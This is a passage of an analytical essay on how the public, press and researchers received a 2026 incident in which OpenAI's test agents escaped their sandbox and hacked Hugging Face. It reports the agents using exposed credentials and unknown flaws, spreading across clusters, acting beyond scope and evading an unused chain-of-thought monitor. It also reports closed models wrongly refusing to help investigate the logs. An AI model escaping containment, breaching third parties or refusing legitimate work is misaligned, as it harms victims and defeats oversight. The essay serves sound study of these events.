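Seth's argument about attention is stronger. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it, but Patel's opening paragraph says that humans remained more or less in the dark about the scope of the conspiracy. That decision easily becomes a detail in a story about civilisations. Patel also criticises OpenAI, calling AI training "kinda sloppy" and suggesting that the company got lazy about checking for cheats. Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, would have preferred a drier account, closer to an official crash report, though it would probably have reached far fewer people. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) said Patel's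 version appealed to people because they could understand it.

### The case for intentional language

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that humanlike wording helps people predict what agents will do. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than "Stockfish is multiplying numbers", even though Stockfish has no feelings about its king. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. Goedecke argues that a person who thought of agents as broadly humanlike would have been less surprised when they cooperated, divided into planners and workers, and, in some cases, argued about taking part.

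Part of this is hindsight. People also refuse to cooperate, give up and betray each other, so a humanlike account could have explained almost any outcome. Thinking of agents as humanlike is more useful when it changes what somebody does next. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 4 July, it fixed the hole that agents had used, but within days they had found another way out. An engineer who thought of the episode as a bug would have stopped at the fix, while one who thought of the agents as trying to reach the internet would have expected them to keep looking.

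Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that too little anthropomorphism is also dangerous, because people who think of these systems as mere tools will underestimate how active and clever they are. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, found that a person's employer does not predict which side they take in this debate. Shevlin's colleague Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants researchers to drop words such as "suicide" and "self-sacrificing". At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, insists that AI is a tool, while a researcher known online as roon thinks that picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people better for the future.

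### Why some incidents become large stories

Meta also found that its agents had behaved in ways similar to OpenAI's, but that disclosure never became as big a story as Hugging Face. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It analyses all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports. It warns that the database is not a representative sample of AI harms, because the press prefers surprising or controversial cases, and harms that nobody has yet clearly described tend to go unreported.

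One case study shows how a story stayed in the news because each new participant gave reporters another reason to write. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. The police never recovered an image, but parents organised meetings, the school responded to them, the police opened an investigation and legislators took an interest. Reports from Britain began to appear after the local council acknowledged the case.

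The Hugging Face intrusion had the same advantage. It had a named victim and an unidentified attacker that turned out to be one of the best-known companies in the world, and the August reports included thousands of words of the agents' own messages that journalists could quote. When a company reports what it found by searching its own records, journalists have no injured party to interview. The Philadelphia tip also fits this account. It did almost no harm and came late in a long run of incidents, but a police department was willing to complain about it in public. These are only a few cases, though, and the database cannot settle the question, because the number of reports filed under an incident depends heavily on how long one volunteer kept searching.

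Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI risks news sites cover on a larger scale. They collected 31,252 English-language articles from 115 news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories of risk, and checked samples of the output by hand.

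Priorities varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people ranged from 31.1% of articles in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. Failures of AI systems themselves, the category that best fits an agent incident, were not among the leading topics. They appeared most often in Israel and the United States, in about a fifth of each country's articles.

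The American articles also differed by the outlet's political leaning. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets, which worried about governments using AI to push a leftist agenda, and in 36.2% of articles from left-wing outlets, which worried about far-right propaganda. When AI systems failed, left-wing outlets tended to describe weak products with easily broken guardrails, while right-wing outlets tended to describe dangerous capabilities and the possible end of humanity. Coverage of the 2026 incidents later split in a similar way, between a careless company and a rogue AI.

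The percentages are better supported than the contrast in wording, which Allaham and colleagues illustrate with examples but do not count. They could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, and right-wing outlets supplied under 6% of the American sample. The data also end before agents were in wide use. The findings give some reason to expect left-wing and right-wing readers to see different versions of an agent incident, but nobody has yet shown that this happened with Hugging Face.

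### Does humanlike wording excuse the company?

Cools and Khlaaf's worry is older than AI agents. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) described an "accountability shift", in which people who see a system as having intentions may hold it responsible and lose sight of its developers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that companies might evade responsibility by blaming their AI "agent". Both papers present this as a risk, but neither measured it.

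Richards and colleagues found that, in the AI Incident Database, developers or deployers who responded only when reporters or regulators approached them often blamed a supplier or the user. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated* said an outside firm had assured it that humans wrote the disputed articles. When a hospital algorithm detected sepsis less accurately than advertised, its developer said hospitals had been free to adjust it.

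*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording by editing published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. For example, one version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. American participants each read one version. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for harms in short scenarios. A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Across all groups, 815 people passed the reading checks.

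When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, humanlike wording made little or no difference to any of the three responsibility rankings. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on developers' responsibility and was inconclusive about the responsibility of users and of the AI. The articles about catastrophe made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but did not appear to move blame away from developers. The experiment covered a single reading session and changed the wording while keeping the story the same. A frame usually changes the story too, for instance by leaving out the reduced safeguards, so the result does not fully rule out that the rogue frame shifts blame away from developers.

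People who emphasise a machine's agency may even blame its makers more. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that participants who stressed an AI system's role in a harmful decision blamed its developers more, while those who rejected the idea of blaming machines tended to blame developers less. This correlation may arise because some people blame everyone more readily, but it is the opposite of what accountability shift predicts. Goedecke explains that whether a machine has agency and whether its makers are to blame are unrelated judgements. If a group of overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns have minds.

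The British public seems to have reasoned similarly. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations during tests, YouGov asked Britons who bears the most responsibility for such incidents. 56% chose the company that built and deployed the AI, 14% individual researchers or engineers, 8% government or regulators, and 7% the breached company, while 14% did not know. When asked about prevention, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause.

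These figures are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the critics' claim, that talk of rogue AI leaves the public unable to see who was responsible, but they do not rule out a weaker version. The published answers add up to 99% and do not include the AI, so respondents who blamed it could not say so. YouGov also did not compare people who had read different accounts, and the share of respondents who blamed the company might have been even higher if every headline had been about OpenAI's negligence.

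When people blame a machine, where that blame ends up matters most in court, because an AI system cannot be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a scammer's use of a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. At first the jurors could divide fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI, and 36% of them gave some to the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the relevant judgements, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

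That range is very wide, and the researchers wrote the cases so that victims and users could plausibly share the blame. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI built the models, ran them and wrote their instructions, so there was no separate user to take the machine's share of the blame. Any of that share not assigned to OpenAI or its staff would probably have gone to the company that was hacked.

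## When the company that failed is also the source

Until late August, most of what the public knew about events inside OpenAI's test environment came from OpenAI, the company at fault. People may doubt the honesty, competence or motives of such a source. They may suspect that it is lying or leaving something out, that it doesn't understand or control its own systems, or that it is speaking to win over customers, investors or lawmakers.

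A company can give people reason to think it honest but incompetent with a single statement, as OpenAI did when it admitted that its agents had attacked another company. People who doubt a company's motives may suspect it of exaggerating an incident to make its models look powerful or of playing it down to avoid lawsuits. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs (2026) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who accused OpenAI of something close to both when she called the announcement a masterclass in marketing that underplayed how serious the matter was.

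### Why people believe a confession

People tend to believe a statement that hurts the person making it. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception if the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when arguing for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing for stronger ones.

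OpenAI's admission was risky for the company because Hugging Face had already gone to the police. But not every claim in the announcement was equally damaging. Admitting that it took days to notice the attack can only hurt OpenAI. Reporting that an unreleased model found unknown flaws and broke into a well-defended company is embarrassing, but it also displays a powerful product. The computer scientist John Thickstun, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, thinks OpenAI habitually stresses how dangerous AI is, which investors hear as how powerful it is. So readers have good reason to accept OpenAI's word about its weak monitoring but to want other evidence of the model's abilities. Hugging Face provided some. Before it knew whose agent was responsible, it had concluded from its own logs that an autonomous agent ran the attack.

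A disclosure is also weaker evidence of honesty if the truth was about to come out anyway. Hugging Face's investigators had independently found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could not have counted on staying anonymous. Anthropic's disclosure nine days later is better evidence in this respect, because two of its three victims had not noticed the intrusions and might never have.

### What experiments show about breaking your own bad news

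Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information about themselves before an opponent can. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested the tactic on mock jurors in 1993. In their first experiment, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of a criminal trial. One version left out the damaging evidence about the defendant. In another, the prosecutor raised it, and in the third, the defence lawyer raised it first and the prosecutor repeated it. A second experiment, with 148 students, used a civil trial. In both experiments, the evidence did less harm when the side it hurt raised it first, apparently because jurors then found that side more credible.

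Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to organisations in 2005. Participants rated a company as more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis, and those who found the company more credible also considered the crisis less severe. An early confession may therefore weaken the warning it gives. In three experiments published in 2014, Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe found that consumers also judged a company more favourably when it disclosed a problem itself, and that companies with a poor reputation gained the most.

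In 2003, however, Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams found that stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side was using the tactic on them. Gebru and others did much the same to OpenAI within two days of its announcement. The announcement also revealed only who was behind the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack itself five days earlier, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out.

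These experiments are at best a rough guide to the 2026 incidents. Participants had little at stake and judged a single, complete disclosure in one sitting, whereas OpenAI released its disclosure in instalments over more than two months.

### How people lose trust

In 1993, Slovic, the psychologist who had linked accidents to signal value, reported another obstacle for companies. He and his colleagues asked 103 students to imagine 45 news items about a large nuclear power plant near their homes and rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had a far larger effect than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a local board would have the authority to shut down the plant, which would mean residents no longer had to rely on the managers' word.

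Part of this asymmetry may come from the choice of items, since a cover-up is dramatic and good record-keeping is not. It may also depend on what people already think. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon ran a similar test about genetically modified food with 396 people in Britain in 2004. People with firm views mostly interpreted the news to suit them, but bad news still affected people in the middle more than good news did. Many people are in the middle on AI companies. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, found that 44% of American adults had no opinion on whether to trust OpenAI in March and April 2026, and 73% had none on Anthropic.

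The kind of bad news matters too. The psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist distinguish trust, which is being willing to rely on someone because they seem to share your values or intentions, from confidence, which is expecting, from experience or evidence, that things will go as they should. People can have confidence in a bridge that has stood for fifty years without knowing what its engineers valued. Doubts about a company's competence mainly affect confidence, while doubts about its motives affect trust. Honesty matters to both, because someone who thinks a company lies will also discount the evidence it gives of its competence.

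Earle and Siegrist's research suggests that trust tends to dominate, because people interpret an organization's record of performance according to what they think of its values. Someone who trusts OpenAI may see an escape from a test as an honest mistake at the limits of current know-how, while someone who thinks the company puts profit first may blame the same escape on cutting corners.

### How far the public trusts AI companies

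Even before the incidents, few Americans described AI companies as candid. Laughlin's report, published by the polling company Morning Consult, includes a survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026 that comes close to measuring views of the companies' honesty, competence and motives separately. In it, 13% agreed that American AI companies are upfront about the limits and risks of their products, and 13% that they sincerely want to limit harm. Only 12% called the companies' leaders generally credible and trustworthy, while 24% agreed that the companies are innovative and their technology is impressive. Many people agreed with few statements of any kind. Even the most popular positive statement, that AI companies make information easier to find, got only 31%. So the 87% who didn't call the companies upfront don't necessarily think they are lying.

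Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its annual survey with Bentley University, reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But Gallup asked about businesses in general, including those that only use AI for tasks like scheduling supermarket shifts, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would believe OpenAI's account of a break-in.

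In November 2026 YouGov put a more direct question to Americans. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) concerned the heads of major AI companies, but the words "in general" left respondents to decide for themselves whether they were judging honesty, competence or motives. In Britain, Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported in October that three in five people were not fans of the AI giants. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

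None of these surveys can isolate the effect of the incidents, because none asked the same question shortly before and after a disclosure. Morning Consult's data show that trust in leading AI brands was already slipping after October 2025, months before Hugging Face noticed an intruder. Laughlin notes that the decline coincided with negative news about layoffs, deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health.

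### The Engagious tests: executives' warnings against a real event

The best available evidence on whether people believe AI companies about danger comes from focus groups. Engagious, an American research firm, ran them to find out which arguments for AI safety rules would persuade people on both the left and the right. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* describes two rounds of sessions, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages persuade them and which put them off. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or their scores.

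The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack. The new script started with familiar complaints about AI, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described the attack, possible future disasters and, finally, proposed rules.

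Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. Most participants had never heard of the attack, even though it had made headlines around the world at least three weeks earlier. Many were horrified, and they compared it to *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

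The incident may not explain all of the improvement, because Engagious also made other changes. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which people received much better. It also acknowledged in the second script that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. There was no comparison group and no scores were published, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

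It is still striking that conservatives were the group unmoved by the executives, since Republicans trusted the AI brands in Laughlin's report more than Democrats did (a net 18.8 points versus 10.9). Perhaps people who trust a company to do the right thing also trust it to avoid disaster, so a warning from its boss doesn't alarm them. Or they may have noticed that the executives kept building what they warned about. The tests cannot show which explanation is right.

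The executives' warnings were forecasts, and accepting a forecast means trusting the forecaster's judgement as well as their honesty. Participants had to take much less on trust to believe the Hugging Face story. Much of it came from OpenAI, but the victim confirmed the central fact, and anyone can understand a break-in without a theory about the future of AI.

The story made a distant danger believable, but it did not obviously create support for regulation. Participants in the first round had already backed all six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" as a general idea in both rounds, and some liberals in the second doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

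### How OpenAI's account grew

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack and announced this the next day, but it was slower to give details. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before.

The report of 26 August changed the story more than the short updates of late July had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the alert of 27 June, after which staff had let the test continue. The public learned of that alert 60 days later, five weeks after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the attack. OpenAI looks more honest but less competent for conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also said that the leaders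 responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' message board in early July.

The German wiki episode did more damage to OpenAI's reputation for honesty. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about it. OpenAI denied that any company lawyers had pressured them, which is narrower than denying that executives had. Its statement did not say when it had learned of the episode, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such things. But Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

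A letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) shows how this changed at least one politician's view of the original admission. On 9 September Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He cited an OpenAI employee who had told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". In July a reader could take the Hugging Face attack for a freak accident that OpenAI had promptly admitted, but by September it looked more like the case that OpenAI had been unable to keep private.

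That reading may be too harsh. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and in late September Altman could still call it the most severe event. The later disclosures did not contradict this, but they made the problem look older and more widespread. Readers who have seen an account grow several times will reasonably expect it to grow again, even if every disclosure was accurate.

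### "Partnership", "interacted" and "infiltrated"

OpenAI also lost some credibility through its choice of words. When Altman announced the attack, he thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this". Gebru objected that Hugging Face had caught someone exploiting its security flaws and then learned it was OpenAI. The security expert Marcus Hutchins remarked that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers, not a marketing team, would have written his press release.

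By September reporters were describing the same disclosure in very different terms. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, wrote for the Associated Press that agents had "interacted" with government sites in unexpected ways. CBS News (2026), in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, reported that this happened after the agents went rogue. Moon's (2026) headline was *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*.

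OpenAI disclosed that agents had read public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and "infiltrated" is too strong a word for that. Transluce found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had made a crude, failed attempt to hack the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. "Interacted" is literally accurate for all of these events, but it is too weak for the attempted hack, and using such a mild word for the whole group can hide the worst of them.

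### The warnings from staff

On 29 September *The New York Times* reported internal warnings that OpenAI had not volunteered. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints the article's opening, two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

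Until then, the known failures could mostly be seen as mistakes, such as a flaw nobody had found or an alert that staff misjudged. The emails suggested that executives had heard the concern and put the release date first. In Earle and Siegrist's terms, a problem of confidence had become a problem of trust. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, called for OpenAI's management to go and compared the case to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose maker was accused of knowingly selling it with a dangerous fuel tank.

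OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its AI development, according to a Chinese-language summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Better monitoring also may not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's existing monitoring produced the alert of 27 June and staff chose not to act on it. But the emails were never written for the public, so nobody can dismiss them as marketing, and that makes them better evidence of motives than anything OpenAI announced.

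### What the victim, METR and the UK institute could vouch for

Hugging Face was the most useful check on OpenAI in July because it had its own logs and no reason to protect an unknown attacker. It is a less reliable source on other points. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but attack logs cannot show what another company's managers intended. Hugging Face also made mistakes. Fortune (2026) noticed that it had quietly corrected its account to clarify that the cloud company Modal had not been hacked, and that the agents had exploited something a Modal customer had left open.

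METR could examine the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see, but only on OpenAI's terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that those terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal added that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with the companies they examine, or they lose access. But METR publicly contradicted OpenAI about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face, which counts in its favour. Readers who share Krueger's worry can therefore still rely on METR's findings about the week or so it examined, but should be more cautious about what the narrow scope left out, including most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

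The UK's AI Security Institute sells no models, so it had the least to gain from making one look powerful. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it learned of the institute's findings on 3 August and published its own account the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, one of which was to expose a server holding attack code to the public internet, though the set-up did not work. OpenAI attributed the other actions to "another lab" without naming Anthropic. The institute admitted that it had given the agents no explicit rules for using the internet. That admission went against its own interest, because it made the institute look careless and advertised nothing.

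## The argument that incident reports are marketing

Unlike the UK institute, OpenAI had something to sell, and some readers took its 21 July announcement as a sales pitch. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* repeats a question from X about why these "security incidents" always read as marketing posts. The word "always" matters because people had by then been hearing AI companies describe their own products as dangerous for seven years.

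### From GPT-2 to Mythos

Hype scepticism is a standing expectation that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. Sceptics' favourite example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it worried that people would misuse the model, for instance to mass-produce fake news. Headline writers shortened this reasoning to "too dangerous to release", a phrase people kept using. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, released the full model that November.

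In April 2026 a forum user reposted a 2019 *Slate* article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (surprisetalk, 2026). Someone who uses and loves OpenAI's coding tool replied that the story belonged in a compilation, next to an early image generator that was "too scary" and the rumour that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence internally. The list mixes warnings with boasts, and people who have heard plenty of both from one company may well treat its next warning as another boast. There is also a financial reason to expect exaggeration. Justin Hendrix argues in Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that the trillions invested in AI both require hype and cause it.

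Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in the same month. It said that Mythos could exploit security flaws as well as find them, which the programmer Simon Willison considers a lot more dangerous. According to Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Anthropic gained "cybersecurity street cred" from the buzz around Mythos, and the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI then used increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up. If so, the warning about Mythos worked as advertising, whatever Anthropic intended, and pushed a competitor towards the kind of risk-taking that went wrong in July.

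But the Mythos warning has held up much better than the one about GPT-2. Three months later, OpenAI's agents turned unknown flaws into working attacks on a real company. Mythos 5 also accounted for most of the out-of-scope actions that AISI found in its tests, while nothing comparable to either followed the release of GPT-2.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in an essay called *You're Doing It Wrong* to describe criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The word gave sceptics a name for the work of people who advertise for the industry without being paid. These critics accept the industry's picture of an astonishing technology but present it with dread instead of hope. Vinsel was mostly criticising academics and journalists. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to talk of AI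 destroying humanity, and admitted that Vice's own technology desk was often fond of the genre.

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) extends the term "criti-hype" to AI companies. Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, describes it as criticism that takes the industry's most grandiose claims at face value, so that warnings also work as marketing. Her examples include AI executives who signed open letters about extinction while racing to build the technology. This stretches Vinsel's idea, since an executive who overstates the power of the company's own product is simply hyping it.

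On either definition, the charge of criti-hype is right only if the claims are inflated. Someone who repeats a company's statement that its model can break into other firms' computer systems is spreading hype only if the model can't. Calling a warning criti-hype therefore doesn't show that it is false, and someone still has to check whether the model can do what the company says.

### Was the incident staged?

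Sceptics made four claims about the Hugging Face incident, often in the same breath:

- OpenAI staged it.
- It was real, but OpenAI told it in a way that advertised its models.
- The models are less capable than OpenAI and the press made out.
- Programs cannot intend anything, so there is nothing to fear.

A person can accept one of these and reject the others, and several of the best-known critics did.

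Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected some of these arguments from replies to one of his Bluesky posts. "This is basically a marketing pitch for their models," a user called Coffee Indiana told him, adding that the company making these claims depends on investment. The stronger claim, that OpenAI staged the incident, is based on the reasoning that OpenAI needs investors, that a model powerful enough to escape impresses them, and that everyone vouching for the story has an interest in it. Some people also found it suspicious that Hugging Face didn't sue and that OpenAI took so long to notice.

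Newton called the idea that the incident was marketing ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked one of its partners, and the police were involved. In Platformer, he compares "follow the money" to climate deniers' argument that scientists are in it for the money. A commenter in *Unreleased OpenAI model escapes containment and hacks into HuggingFace* pointed out that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first, so a hoax would have needed its cooperation. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, reproduces a post arguing that if the incident was marketing, either Hugging Face lied to the police or OpenAI thought it was good for business to give another company grounds for a criminal case.

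Weiß found that post in a roundup by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely. Klonick also quotes Mowshowitz as writing that the attack "was not a marketing pitch you morons", but Robert Miles may have written the line, since it closely matches a post of his in the same roundup. Miles argued that no company advertises a product by saying that it sometimes gets out of control and commits felonies. Klonick criticizes OpenAI's announcement but agrees that the company did not orchestrate the breach.

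The suspicious details have ordinary explanations. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, to be hinting that his company is too small to fight the leading AI firms in court. Delangue instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. On the slow detection, Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, cites Martin Alderson's suggestion that OpenAI was probably running so many tests at once that one misbehaving test would be easy to miss. OpenAI gave a simpler explanation in August. It had software that checks agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

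OpenAI also stopped work it needed. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, had argued that nobody would invent an incident that made them pause training. He promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI turned out to have needed to rearrange its chips anyway. We have only OpenAI's word for how much the pause set it back, so the pause is weaker evidence than the match between the two companies' logs.

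By the autumn, it was very hard to believe that OpenAI had staged the incident. Doing so would have required inventing tens of thousands of agent messages that made the company look careless, and an alert in June that its own staff let pass. OpenAI also confirmed the German wiki episode only after Reuters had reported it, and a company seeking publicity would have had little reason to keep later incidents quiet.

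### "The apology doubles as an advertisement"

The claim that OpenAI presented a real incident as an advertisement is much stronger. Klonick notes that OpenAI could have described a badly configured sandbox, but instead described models so capable and relentless that they escaped. She argues that this description helps a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and concludes that "the apology doubles as an advertisement." She thought the remedy also looked like a way of finding customers, because OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted users access to the same models' defensive abilities.

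Other critics pointed to OpenAI's wording. The company called the incident "unprecedented" and the models' abilities "state-of-the-art", which *Quick notes* paraphrases as a boast about making AI without equal. Combs reports Timnit Gebru's complaint that she had expected somebody to go to prison, but the conversation had moved from what OpenAI had done to "model capabilities" and rogue models. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, imagined a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilt into the neighbourhood, a case in which nobody would marvel at the chemical.

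In October the journalist Eoin Higgins directed the same complaint at the press. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) warns reporters and researchers against "mindlessly repeating AI company ad copy". He cites a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, where OpenAI's Michael Dalton called the incident a watershed for computer security. As Higgins acknowledges, Dalton also stressed in the talk that agents can only use the privileges they manage to obtain.

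Newton concedes that this is a better argument than the claim that the incident was staged, but doubts that any benefit to OpenAI outweighs the risk of a model nobody can control. Klonick's argument requires only that OpenAI described the incident as flatteringly as it could after it happened. That could be true even if the incident hurt OpenAI overall, so Newton's doubt doesn't refute it.

Her description of the July announcement is fair. The August report is harder to read as an advertisement because OpenAI said in it that the incident should never have occurred and listed warning signs it had missed, although it also called its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative". It is much less clear whether the flattering version brought in any business. Klonick gives no figures for sales or investment, and she quotes a security expert, Jake Williams, who asked why any enterprise would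 trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if the cause was a failure of its own controls. Another problem, raised in the forum discussion of the hoax theory, is that people frightened by an advertisement may call for a ban instead of subscribing.

Hugging Face also had a commercial interest in how the attack was described, because its business benefits when people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its account, the leading closed models refused to help investigate the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Alexander accepts that this is true but calls it spin. Delangue shared posts praising the Chinese model's "heroic stand", although the model had only read the logs after the attackers had got what they wanted. The attack was real, even though both companies described it to their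 own advantage.

Gebru and Klonick both think the flattering version hid something serious, so their argument is also no reason to relax. Klonick wants lawmakers to regulate companies' careless testing before worrying about overpowerful machines.

### Were the models less capable than reported?

Klonick ends her article by saying that the models escaped "because someone left the door open." Marcus quotes a blunter version from Jared Kubin, a hedge fund investor. According to Kubin, the agents' "civilizations" were just programs writing text files to a shared drive, and the famous hack began with 14 working credentials that were publicly available. The argument is that the containment was poor and getting through it took little skill, so the incident is weak evidence about what the models can do.

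OpenAI's timeline supports part of this. On 10 July, an agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face was also unusually easy to attack because, as Alderson notes, its service has to run untrusted models and code constantly.

But the exposed credentials only got the agents started. On 11 July they exploited two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, one that let them read files they should not have had access to and another that let them run commands. By the next day they had spread from a single worker machine to several clusters and were collecting passwords across four regions. All of this happened outside OpenAI's badly built sandbox. Hugging Face had described much the same sequence on 16 July, in a passage that Willison quotes, before it knew whose models were responsible.

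Higgins wrote after all this came out, and some of his premises are wrong. He says that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do", but OpenAI and METR both report that these agents were supposed to work separately. He also argues that either OpenAI had permitted access to Hugging Face or its guardrails were inadequate. The guardrails were inadequate, but that doesn't mean the agents were unskilled.

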